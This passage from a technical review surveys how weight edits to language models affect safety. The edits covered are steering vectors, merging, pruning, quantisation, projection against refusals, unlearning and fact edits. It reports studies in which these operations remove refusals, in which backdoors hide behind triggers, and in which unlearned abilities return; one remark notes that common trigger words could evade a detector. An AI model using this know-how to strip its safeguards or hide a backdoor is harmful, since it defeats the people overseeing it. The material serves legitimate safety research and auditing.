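If the runs changed two weights by (0.5, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4), subtracting the second change from the first gives the direction (0.8, 0). The second weight changed by the same amount in both runs, perhaps because both datasets had the same format or subject, so its changes cancel. A developer can then add the direction to the weights or subtract it.

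The method reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than activation steering did, and gave stronger control before general ability suffered. It also partly reversed the sycophancy and the loss of refusals that ordinary fine-tuning had introduced, while keeping the skill that the fine-tuning had taught.

A separate team, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), compared the two approaches in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They used a language model to score sycophancy from 0 to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first two columns show attempts to raise sycophancy, and the third shows attempts to lower it in a test where the unaltered model scored 92.1.

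| Method | Raised, Llama | Raised, Qwen | Lowered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.6 | 4.4 | 92.1 |
| Activation steering | 63.9 | 90.5 | 53.7 |
| Single task vector | 89.6 | 60.1 | 32.3 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 87.1 | 91.0 | 24.9 |
| Training-free task vector | 94.6 | 89.8 | 14.6 |

Contrastive weight steering clearly outperformed activation steering on Llama, but only barely on Qwen. It could also sharply lower mathematics scores. Using it to raise sycophancy in Qwen cut the model's score on school mathematics from 78.5% to 63.8%, compared with 75.7% under activation steering. Using it to make Llama hallucinate less cut the mathematics score from 77.1% to 0.3%, but lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge by only four points. This gap suggests that the altered Llama model had stopped working through problems properly, or had stopped giving answers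 the scorer could read.

The last row is Perin and colleagues' own method. They take a steering direction from the model's activations and compute a rank-one weight change that pushes a typical input in that direction. This involves no fine-tuning, but users can add, subtract and combine the results like other task vectors, which makes the term "task vector" harder to define. It is better understood as a weight difference that someone intends to do arithmetic with, however it was produced.

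### What merged models inherit

In 2024 Hammoud and colleagues reported that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the merged model. They measured this by running an automatic classifier over answers to fixed prompts. To address the problem, they generated safety data and used it to optimise each merge.

Ma and colleagues tested the question more systematically. They merged each of two kinds of task vector into three base models, using four methods at five strengths, which gave 120 merged models. One kind came from mathematics training and the other from a model altered to stop refusing. They counted how many of 400 harmful requests got a harmful answer, and two judge models had to agree that an answer was harmful.

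| Base model | Unmerged | With mathematics | With refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | down to 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | down to 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The team's own checks found that the apparent benefit of the mathematics vector came mostly from an error in scoring requests for copyrighted text. The harm from the refusal-removing vector is real, and on Qwen and Llama it grew steadily with the vector's strength. Mistral, which refused least to begin with, got worse with either vector. The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the task vector matters rather than the merging algorithm.

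That conclusion is limited because each of these merges combined a base model with a single task vector, which amounts to one fine-tuning run applied at partial strength. The methods differ mainly in how they resolve conflicts between task vectors, and a single vector has nothing to conflict with. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the strength of a change but little about the effect of having several parents.

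Models built on Qwen and Llama looked equally safe when tested with the fixed prompts. When the team actively searched for ways past the refusals, success rates rose by about 20 points on average for the Qwen models and by about 3 for the Llama models. Ma and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to the base models.

A smaller experiment does put two parent models in competition. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B for safety. One learned to grade medical requests on a four-point scale of harm, and the other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two copies in equal parts.

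| Model | Harm graded correctly | Disguised requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the grading, even though both parents had been trained for safety. These merges would have passed a test of refusals alone. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions overall. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, and where the two vectors had opposite signs, its sign prevailed 73.5% of the time.

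The refusal model had also been trained on far more data, 262,000 examples against about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on 9,000, averaging and TIES still destroyed the grading. DARE with TIES recovered a little of it (20.0%), but the merged model's refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The choice of method clearly mattered here, where the two vectors conflicted. The difference in vector size seems to be part of the explanation, but the retrained model also refused less before merging, and nobody has yet merged the original vectors after scaling them to equal size.

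Some merges move a safety-trained model back towards its base model by mixing the two. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B in a range of proportions. Safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards those of the base, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That is plausible for these two models but not mathematically guaranteed. An average of weights need not behave like an average of its parent models, as the network that always outputs zero shows.

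Merging can also restore a model's safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found that interpolating between the weight changes from specialist training and those from safety training made specialist models safer while keeping them useful (*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*). *SafeMERGE* merges in layers from a safety-trained model only where the fine-tuned layers deviate from safe behaviour.

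### Pruning as a mask

Pruning multiplies each weight by 1 or 0:

$$W'=M\odot W$$

M is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. In the matrix W from the earlier sections, the smallest nonzero weight is the 1 in the second row. Removing it changes the output for x = (1, 2) from (2, 7) to (2, 6).

A small weight can still matter if its input is large. Wanda, another common method, therefore multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input, measured on sample text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row. If the first input number is typically around 10 and the second around 1, the second row's weights of 1 and 3 score 10 and 3, so Wanda removes the 3. The developer's choice of sample text therefore affects which weights are removed. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed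 Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested this kind of pruning with harmful instructions as the sample and with ordinary text, to see how much the choice affects whether the model still refuses.

Developers can also remove whole layers, which is called depth pruning. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) did this to several families of small models and found that every family refused fewer unsafe prompts. Refusal rates fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The study counted refusals by matching phrases, which is often unreliable, but here it agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 sampled answers.

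Further training after pruning can restore a model's refusals, including refusals of harmless prompts. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining that included safety examples reproduced this pattern. Retraining entirely on other skills left a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, which would look like an improvement if only the harmless prompts were tested.

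Some pruning is meant to change a model's behaviour rather than save memory. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removes weights that contribute to unsafe answers. It reports good trade-offs from pruning in small rounds, but removing 3% of the weights in a single pass cut a usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also prunes weights involved in harmful output. This made refusals more common in models with safety training and less common in models without it. The effect of pruning on refusals therefore depends on which weights are removed and what the model had learned before.

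### Quantisation as rounding

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse scale. If s is the step between values, then

$$W'=s\cdot\text{round}(W/s)$$

Quantising with a step of 0.1 rounds the weights 0.237 and 0.212 to 0.2, and someone with only the rounded file can't tell them apart. In a 4-bit file, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and small groups of weights share a scale. If 64 weights share two 16-bit numbers that set their scale, those numbers add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file uses 4.5 bits per weight.

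ROME edits a model with a rank-one change to one matrix, whereas quantisation rounds nearly every weight in many matrices, shifting each by up to half a rounding step, usually in no simple pattern.

This arithmetic may explain why, as Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024, knowledge that models had apparently unlearned came back after quantisation. Suppose a weight of 0.237 helps to store a dangerous fact and unlearning lowers it to 0.212. Both values round to 0.2, so rounding erases the change. A change to 0.14 would survive, because it rounds to 0.1. Developers who unlearn by fine-tuning tend to keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, which makes those changes more likely to be lost in rounding. A student that starts from random weights and is trained by distillation shouldn't have this problem, because its weights were never close to the original's.

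Rounding may likewise erase part of what a safety adapter added if somebody merges the adapter into its base model and then quantises the result. Keeping the adapter separate at full precision would avoid this.

Someone can also prepare a model deliberately so that it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantisation.

### Refusals at lower precision

Users rarely intend any of this when they download a 4-bit copy, and they often check only whether it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough, using 45 quantised versions of six models with up to seven billion weights. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality dropped by less than 2 points or improved. One more version came close to meeting the same criteria.

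Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points, although its quality score rose by 8. That score measures similarity to reference texts, so the rise may be weak evidence that the model improved. Two language models judged the refusals and agreed on 89.9% of the items they both labelled. The main judge found no change in refusal rate above 3 points for any version in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format.

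Quantisation has a milder effect on refusals of medical requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models at three levels of precision. At 16 bits, the models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider spread than any change quantisation caused. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best of the five, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits.

These audits can't separate the effect of rounding from the effect of disturbing the weights in any way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, built controls to separate the two. If rounding turns 0.237 into 0.2, the error is −0.037. One control reversed the sign of every error, so this weight became 0.274. Six others used errors of the same overall size, either shuffled among neighbouring weights or drawn at random.

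Two of the three models changed significantly when quantised to 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B more often continued a harmful answer that someone had started for it, while Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with disguised harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points, and a positive number means more harmful compliance.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
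| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Other errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The other errors had an average effect close to zero, and reversing the real error seemed to reverse the effect, though neither reversed result was significant by itself. Doubling or halving the error scaled the effect up or down. So the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. Llama's shift was not a clear gain in safety, because the 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like attacks.

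The study is small. A judge model that undercounted harm supplied most of the labels, and the author was the only human rater. His labels put the Qwen shift at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. In the test that started the model's answer for it, rounding to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled, which is why averages are needed.

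Kaya and Kadadekar also disagree about GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with 5 points fewer harmful requests. The prompts and the software differed, and either could explain the gap. But a reader could not have predicted either result from the model, the method and the number of bits alone.

### Do the two properties justify separate classes?

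When a model is merged from several parents, a developer needs to check each parent's faults, the parents must share an ancestor, and a larger change may crowd out a smaller one. None of this requires a separate class for merging, because a record can list the parents and the share and size of each one's change, just as it can name a distilled student's teacher. The number of parents alone predicts little about the result. In one case, merging two safety-trained parents produced a model that could no longer grade harm, but adding a safety-trained parent can also repair a model.

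The developer's intention to leave behaviour alone predicts even less. Removing layers lowered refusals in every model family tested, 4-bit rounding raised them in some cases and lowered them in others, and 8-bit rounding left them roughly unchanged. Grouping all three as "compression" would mainly indicate that the developer has probably checked general ability but may not have checked refusals.

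Like directional projection, pruning and quantisation add no new content to a model, and repeating either with the same mask or scale changes nothing further. These properties are a more useful basis for classification than the aim of saving memory, because they also cover pruning done for safety, but they don't predict whether the model will still refuse the requests it refused before. The record for a quantised model should at least identify the exact build, because a safety test of one 4-bit copy may not hold for another.

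## Which weight changes can be undone, and which can be detected afterwards?

A developer who quantises a model usually keeps the full-precision file and can undo the change by loading it again. A hospital that downloaded only the 4-bit copy can't, because rounding has made weights identical that used to differ. People use the word "reversible" for both situations and for at least two others:

- Restoration: someone kept the original file and goes back to it.
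- Inversion: someone knows what the change was and computes the original weights from the altered ones.
- Recovery: someone has only altered weights and works out what the original was.
- Relearning: further training brings the old behaviour back, whatever happens to the weights.

Restoration works for every operation, so it can't tell one from another. The other three give more varied answers:

| Operation | Restoration | Inversion | Recovery | Relearning |
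|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Only with the saved ΔW | None known | Often |
| LoRA, merged | Yes | Yes, with the adapter | From several versions of one model | Often |
| Distillation | Yes, for the student | Only with the saved ΔW, if the student began as a trained model | None known | Fast from old weights, slow from random ones |
| Model editing | Yes | Only with the saved ΔW | Old answers often, old weights no | Little evidence |
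| Partial projection | Yes | Yes, with the direction and strength | None known | Varies by model |
| Full projection | Yes | Only with the removed part | No | Varies by model |
| Averaging two models | Yes | Yes, with either parent | None known | Little evidence |
| Pruning | Yes | Only with the removed weights | No | Partly, depending on the data |
| Quantisation | Yes | Only with the rounding errors | No | Little evidence |

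"None known" describes the state of research and could change. A plain "no" under recovery means the altered file no longer contains the information.

### Inverting a known change

Subtracting the adapter's update, BA, from the merged matrix undoes the merge. If two models have been averaged equally, someone who has one of them can recover the other almost as easily, since W_A = 2W′ − W_B, where W′ is the average.

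A partial projection of strength a multiplies W by I − a ddᵀ, so undoing it takes slightly more algebra. Suppose the inverse has the form I + c ddᵀ. Because d has length one, multiplying the two gives I + (c − a − ac) ddᵀ, and the second term vanishes when c = a/(1 − a). So

$$W=\left(I+\frac{a}{1-a}\,dd^{\top}\right)W'$$

In the earlier example, d was (0.6, 0.8), and a projection at half strength turned the output (1, 2) into (0.34, 1.12), whose component along d is 1.1. With a = 0.5, the factor a/(1 − a) is 1, so the inverse adds 1 × 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.66, 0.88) and restores (1, 2). The same method undoes an amplification, with the factor −a/(1 + a).

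The inverse becomes more sensitive to rounding error as a approaches 1. At a = 0.99, it multiplies the component along d by 100, including any rounding error in the stored weights. At a = 1, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can recover the original because different originals give the same result. For example, the outputs (1, 2) and (1.6, 2.8) differ only along d, so a full projection turns both into (−0.32, 0.24).

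A developer can still prepare for this by saving what the projection removes. That is the row of numbers dᵀW, which for the small matrix W is (2.0, 2.4), and

$$W=W'+d\,(d^{\top}W)$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the row has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than a full copy of the matrix.

Knowing how someone made a change is less useful for undoing it than having the change itself. The recipe for a ROME edit, for example, consists of a key, a new value and a vector that limits side effects, but it doesn't include the old value that the edit overwrote. A log of a full fine-tuning run has a similar weakness in practice, because the data and settings allow someone to repeat the run only from the original weights.

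### Recovering originals from altered files

In 2024, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen presented Spectral DeTuning, a method that recovers the weights a model had before fine-tuning. It requires several versions of that model fine-tuned with LoRA, each with its adapter merged in.

A single merged version is not enough to recover the original weights, because subtracting any matrix of the same rank as the adapter gives a candidate that fits as well as the true original. Each further version narrows the choice, because the original must be one low-rank change away from every version. If the adapters act along unrelated directions and rounding is negligible, three versions are in principle enough to leave a single candidate. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the change, so this argument doesn't apply to it. This matters for safety because a developer who adds safety training by LoRA and then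 releases several merged versions may unintentionally let others recover the weights from before that training.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests a way to undo an edit using only the edited model, without access to the original matrix or the edited fact. The method is based on the idea that an edit strong enough to change an answer should stand out among the strongest directions of the edited matrix, so it removes the strongest few and keeps the rest. The test covered 310 models per architecture, each with one ROME edit, and checked whether the next token matched the original model's. The figures are percentages.

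| Model | Old answer back, one direction removed | Old answer back, best result | New answer still given at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Removing 10 to 15 directions gave the best results. Someone without the original weights couldn't check which number was best, but accuracy changed little within that range. The first column fits a separate measurement of how similar the edited matrix's strongest direction is to the edit itself. In GPT-2 XL the two were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 the similarity was 0.20, and the edit was spread over several directions.

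This recovers old answers but doesn't restore the original weights. Deleting the strongest directions is itself a full projection, and it also deletes whatever else those directions contained. In the two-by-two ROME example, where the edit turned the identity matrix into one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), removing the strongest direction would leave a matrix of zeros. Removing 15 directions from a real matrix does less damage because it has thousands.

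Deleting whole directions also undoes edits that someone may want to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo some edits and spare the others. Their method keeps the strong directions but learns to shrink individual entries within them. They assume the original model is unavailable, so they use the cruder deletion to estimate its answers. In the main test, they made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50. For the facts to undo, the table gives the percentage of next tokens that matched the original model. For the facts to keep, it gives the percentage that matched the edited model. All figures come from the CounterFact benchmark.

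| Editing method and model | Facts to undo, before → after | Facts to keep, after |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 21 → 96 | 74 |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 31 → 84 | 90 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 28 → 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 47 → 82 | 84 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 24 → 62 | 70 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 21 → 59 | 55 |

The "before" figures are well above zero because the test used reworded prompts, on which some edits had not fully worked. MEMIT's edits were usually harder to undo, probably because they are spread over several layers. AlphaEdit, which also edits several layers, gave 50% and 57% on Llama 3. Undoing one edit at a time disturbed the others less. For one method that edits facts in sequence, 92.7% of the kept answers on Llama 3 survived when one edit was undone, compared with 80% when 50 were undone at once.

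Jiang and colleagues also tried editing the selected facts back with AlphaEdit. On CounterFact, this preserved the other edits better than their own method did, but on zsRE, the other benchmark, their method did better. So it isn't yet clear that undoing an edit requires more than a second edit.

Both studies score only the next token, so they may overstate how complete the recovery is. When Jiang and colleagues forced edited models to begin with the original model's first token, the following tokens matched the original's 37% to 57% of the time. Selective reversal also requires already knowing which facts the edits changed, so any error in identifying them carries over into the reversal.

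### Refusals that return while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues asked whether a change written into the weights survives ordinary fine-tuning. They applied a projection against refusals to five models, fully in the three Llama models and at varying strengths in the other two. They then trained every weight of each altered model, in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used general instruction data in which, by their estimate, about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. Neither dataset was chosen to repair the models. A judge model counted how many of 100 harmful requests each version refused:

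| Model | Original | After projection | Then supervised fine-tuning | Then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the projection's effect on average, and RLHF removed about 2%. The two set-ups used different data and settings, and the team declined to compare them formally, so these figures don't show that RLHF generally removes less of the effect. One plausible reason for the gap is that supervised examples give the model complete refusals to copy, while under RLHF a model that almost never refuses seldom produces a refusal that can be rewarded.

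After the projection and supervised training, SOLAR refused 62% of requests, close to the 60% it refused at the start. As a control, the team gave the unaltered models the same training. The unaltered SOLAR then refused 79%, so the projection was still lowering SOLAR's refusal rate by 17 percentage points. Across all five models, the controls refused 94% on average, about 33 points more than the altered models.

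To see what had happened to the weights, the team measured how much each matrix wrote along d at each stage:

$$\rho=\frac{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\|-\|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\|-\|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

A ρ of 0 means the edit is fully in place, and a ρ of 1 means the matrix writes as strongly along d as it did originally. Averaged over all 20 training runs, ρ was 0.004, which gives the figure of 0.4% restored. Half of those runs involved a different change, which made answers shorter. In the runs where supervised fine-tuning followed the projection, ρ averaged 0.010 and never reached 0.02, even though most of the refusals had come back.

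Even these figures may overstate the repair, because ρ counts anything new along d. In the small matrix, for example, the projection removed the row (2.0, 2.4). If later training adds (0.24, −0.20) along d, the added row is a tenth as long as the removed one, so ρ is 0.1. But the two rows are perpendicular, so none of the original has returned. A stricter measure counts only the part of the training update that points back towards the original weights. By that measure, fine-tuning reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%. Training had changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but most of that change was unrelated to what the projection had removed.

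The models must therefore have regained their refusals in some other way. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models used existing pathways or formed new ones, but don't settle which. They measured only the matrices where they had made most of the edit, and neither measure would detect a repair that works through several layers together.

The edit's effect on answer length lasted longer on average. The edit had shortened the average answer by 47 tokens, and supervised fine-tuning restored only about 8 of them, perhaps because the training data contained little that encouraged length. The three Llama models kept all of the effect, while Qwen3 kept about 29% of it and SOLAR kept none. After RLHF, the mean answer was 59.4 tokens long, compared with 95.9 after the same RLHF without the edit, so the brevity came from the edit.

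An inspector who checked only the weights would have found the edit almost intact in models that had largely stopped behaving as intended. Anyone who alters weights to improve safety therefore has a reason to repeat the behavioural tests after every round of training.

### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning has the same weakness, and it is more worrying here because the behaviour that returns is one that someone tried to remove. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of small experiments with different ways of unlearning.

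 Almost all of them suppressed the unwanted ability at first, and further training typically restored it immediately.

The MUDMAN paper hypothesizes that ordinary unlearning leaves the parts of a network that hold an ability dormant, so that gradient descent can't find them to erase them, but a little training reactivates them. The paper's unlearning method, also called MUDMAN, therefore keeps a second copy of the model that constantly relearns the ability, and uses that copy to find what to erase in the main one.

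The method also limits side effects. For each weight, it compares the change that would erase the ability with the change that would preserve everything else, and applies the erasing change only if both have the same sign. For example, if erasing calls for changes of (−0.3, +0.2) to two weights and preserving calls for (−0.1, −0.4), the first weight changes by −0.3 and the second stays the same. In the reported tests, the method improved on an earlier one called TAR by 40%, and this rule accounted for most of that improvement.

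The comparison used a simplified version of TAR without its first stage, and the largest model had only about a billion weights. Every trial allowed a fixed amount of relearning. The results show that an ability can be made slower to return, which is weaker than the team's goal of "irreversible" unlearning. Distilling the model into a student with random weights also slowed relearning, but took much more compute.

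When an unlearned ability returns in this way, the weights may not return to their original values. The refusal experiments suggest that they often won't, so the distance between a file and its original is a poor measure of how close the ability is to returning.

### Detecting a change with the base model to hand

Someone who has both W and W′ can easily see that the weights differ, but it is harder to tell what the difference does. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) investigated this using the strongest directions of ΔW, taking 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. They ran ordinary conversations through the model and recorded how closely its activations aligned with each direction. Their method flags a later input if its alignment with any of these directions falls outside the normal range.

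The tests used models with backdoors that switch off their safeguards, and models that had unlearned a subject. The false alarm rate is the percentage of ordinary conversations flagged.

| Change | Triggered or forbidden inputs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors by LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 66.7–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors by full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93.3–100% | 0.6% |
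| Backdoors by reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of the Harry Potter books | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The 93% to 100% range in the paper's summary of the backdoor results leaves out the LoRA case, at 66.7%. The team thinks this case did worse because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The explanation is reasonable, but it suggests a weakness that an attacker could exploit by choosing common words on purpose.

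The method detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it, so it can't certify a file in advance. An inspector who never types the trigger will see nothing unusual. The method can still reveal a model's tendencies. Applied to three popular chat models, it found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen2.5-7B and one or two in each of the others. When given suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Failing to find a direction is weaker evidence than finding one. Political content, for example, made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but produced no direction that matched the search.

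In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make altered models describe their own changes. They made 4,760 small fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter which, when added to an altered model, makes it name its topic. A judge model scored answers for the remaining 100 from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic. The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly and 1.38 for inferring the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions.

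The adapter was trained only on rank-one changes, but it also worked on LoRA changes of higher rank. With full fine-tuning, it did well on Gemma3-4B and less well on Qwen3-4B. It can therefore work on changes made by different operations, but it depends heavily on their subject. A second adapter, trained to summarise news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22 on its own task and 1.22 on hidden topics, no better than asking the model directly. The topic adapter similarly failed on news.

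The method also could not find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour involving basketball without learning what triggers it. Using the method on a new base model would also require making thousands of labelled examples, and real fine-tuning usually changes many behaviours at once.

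### What shows in the altered file alone

Without the base model, detection depends much more on which operation changed the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the changed weights W′ instead of the difference ΔW, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others.

Single edits are an exception. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes training part of each model to identify the inserted answer from the edited matrix. After training on 600 edits, it correctly identified the answer for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model, and for 87% to nearly 100% of edits involving kinds of fact not seen in training. However, the training examples came from the same original models as the test edits. Someone with only a suspect file would presumably have to train on a copy that already contains the unknown edit.

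Some operations can be detected by inspecting the weights. A pruned file may contain large numbers of exact zeros, and a quantised one has only a few distinct values in each group. A full projection should also leave a clear mark, since dᵀW′ = 0 means that the matrix has no output along d. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce dozens of matrices that all lack output along the same direction. Glass and colleagues measured that supervised fine-tuning restored only about 2% of the original strength along d, so the mark should remain visible even after refusals return. These expectations about full projection follow from the formula and would need to be confirmed on real files. A partial projection only weakens the direction, which is harder to tell from natural variation.

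### Which meaning separates classes?

Whether a change can be inverted depends more on the change itself than on which files someone has or what training comes later. Full projection, pruning and quantisation all turn different original weights into the same result, so knowing the method is never enough to undo them. Merged adapters and partial projections lose information only through rounding.

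But this distinction separates partial projection from full projection, and it groups full projection with quantisation even though the two affect behaviour very differently. It is useful for deciding what a developer must save before making a change, but it would be a poor basis for a class meant to predict safety.

The starting model seems to be a better guide to how long a change will last than whether the change can be inverted. In the refusal experiment, the invertible changes did fade most. Qwen3 and SOLAR, which had partial projections, kept 15% and none of the effect respectively after supervised fine-tuning, while the three Llama models, which had full projections, kept between 38% and 56%. But in the answer-length experiment, all five models received the same kind of amplification, which is always invertible, and Qwen3 and SOLAR again lost most of the effect while the Llama models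 kept it.

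## Do the classes affect safety differently when tested on the same models?

In one study, a projection lowered the refusal rate by 84 percentage points. In another, a quantised copy of a small Llama model refused 68 percentage points less often than the original. These results don't show which kind of change is more dangerous, because the models, prompts and judges all differed. In TamperBench, the closest thing to a common test, Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

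### Nine kinds of tampering

The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. For almost every pairing of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials with different training settings. They reported the most harmful trial that stayed within the 10% limit on lost ability. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives scores from 0 to 1.

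Each of the 21 models had at least one bad result, with a worst-case score above 0.74. For the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller follow-up, larger models were no safer after harmful LoRA training. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, both higher than their eight-billion-weight relatives. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, but mainly because their answers were of lower quality. Averaged over malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although they refused about equally rarely (12% and 10% of the time).

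| Kind of change | Harm score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged | 0.35 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| All malicious kinds averaged | 0.85 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Harmful data, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | Mean of 21 |
| Harmful data, LoRA | 0.81 | Mean of 21 |
| Four other kinds of harmful fine-tuning | 0.76–0.84 | Mean of 21 |
| Altered internal representations, weights unchanged | Comparatively mild rise | Those with seven to eight billion weights |

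Full fine-tuning and LoRA differed by 0.01. Three other kinds of harmful training also used LoRA and drew examples from the same collection, differing only in the text added around the examples. Their means ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, so that text mattered several times as much as the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Whether the data were harmful mattered far more. Harmless and harmful training used the same number of examples and the same range of settings, yet their scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were about half the scale apart.

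Only the data is "harmless" in this category, because the search picked the most harmful of the acceptable trials here too. A hospital adapting a model would pick the settings that gave the best medical answers, so the score of 0.35 is closer to what a bad accident would produce than a typical one.

The result for internal representations is the hardest to interpret. It comes from a single attack, which optimises a few extra input vectors while the model runs, much as prompt tuning does. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so the team used one fixed configuration instead of searching over 40 trials. The milder effect may be due to this smaller search, so it is weak evidence that changing activations is safer than changing weights.

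### How the defences did

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models with eight billion weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of general ability, from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models' harm scores after tampering still averaged at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

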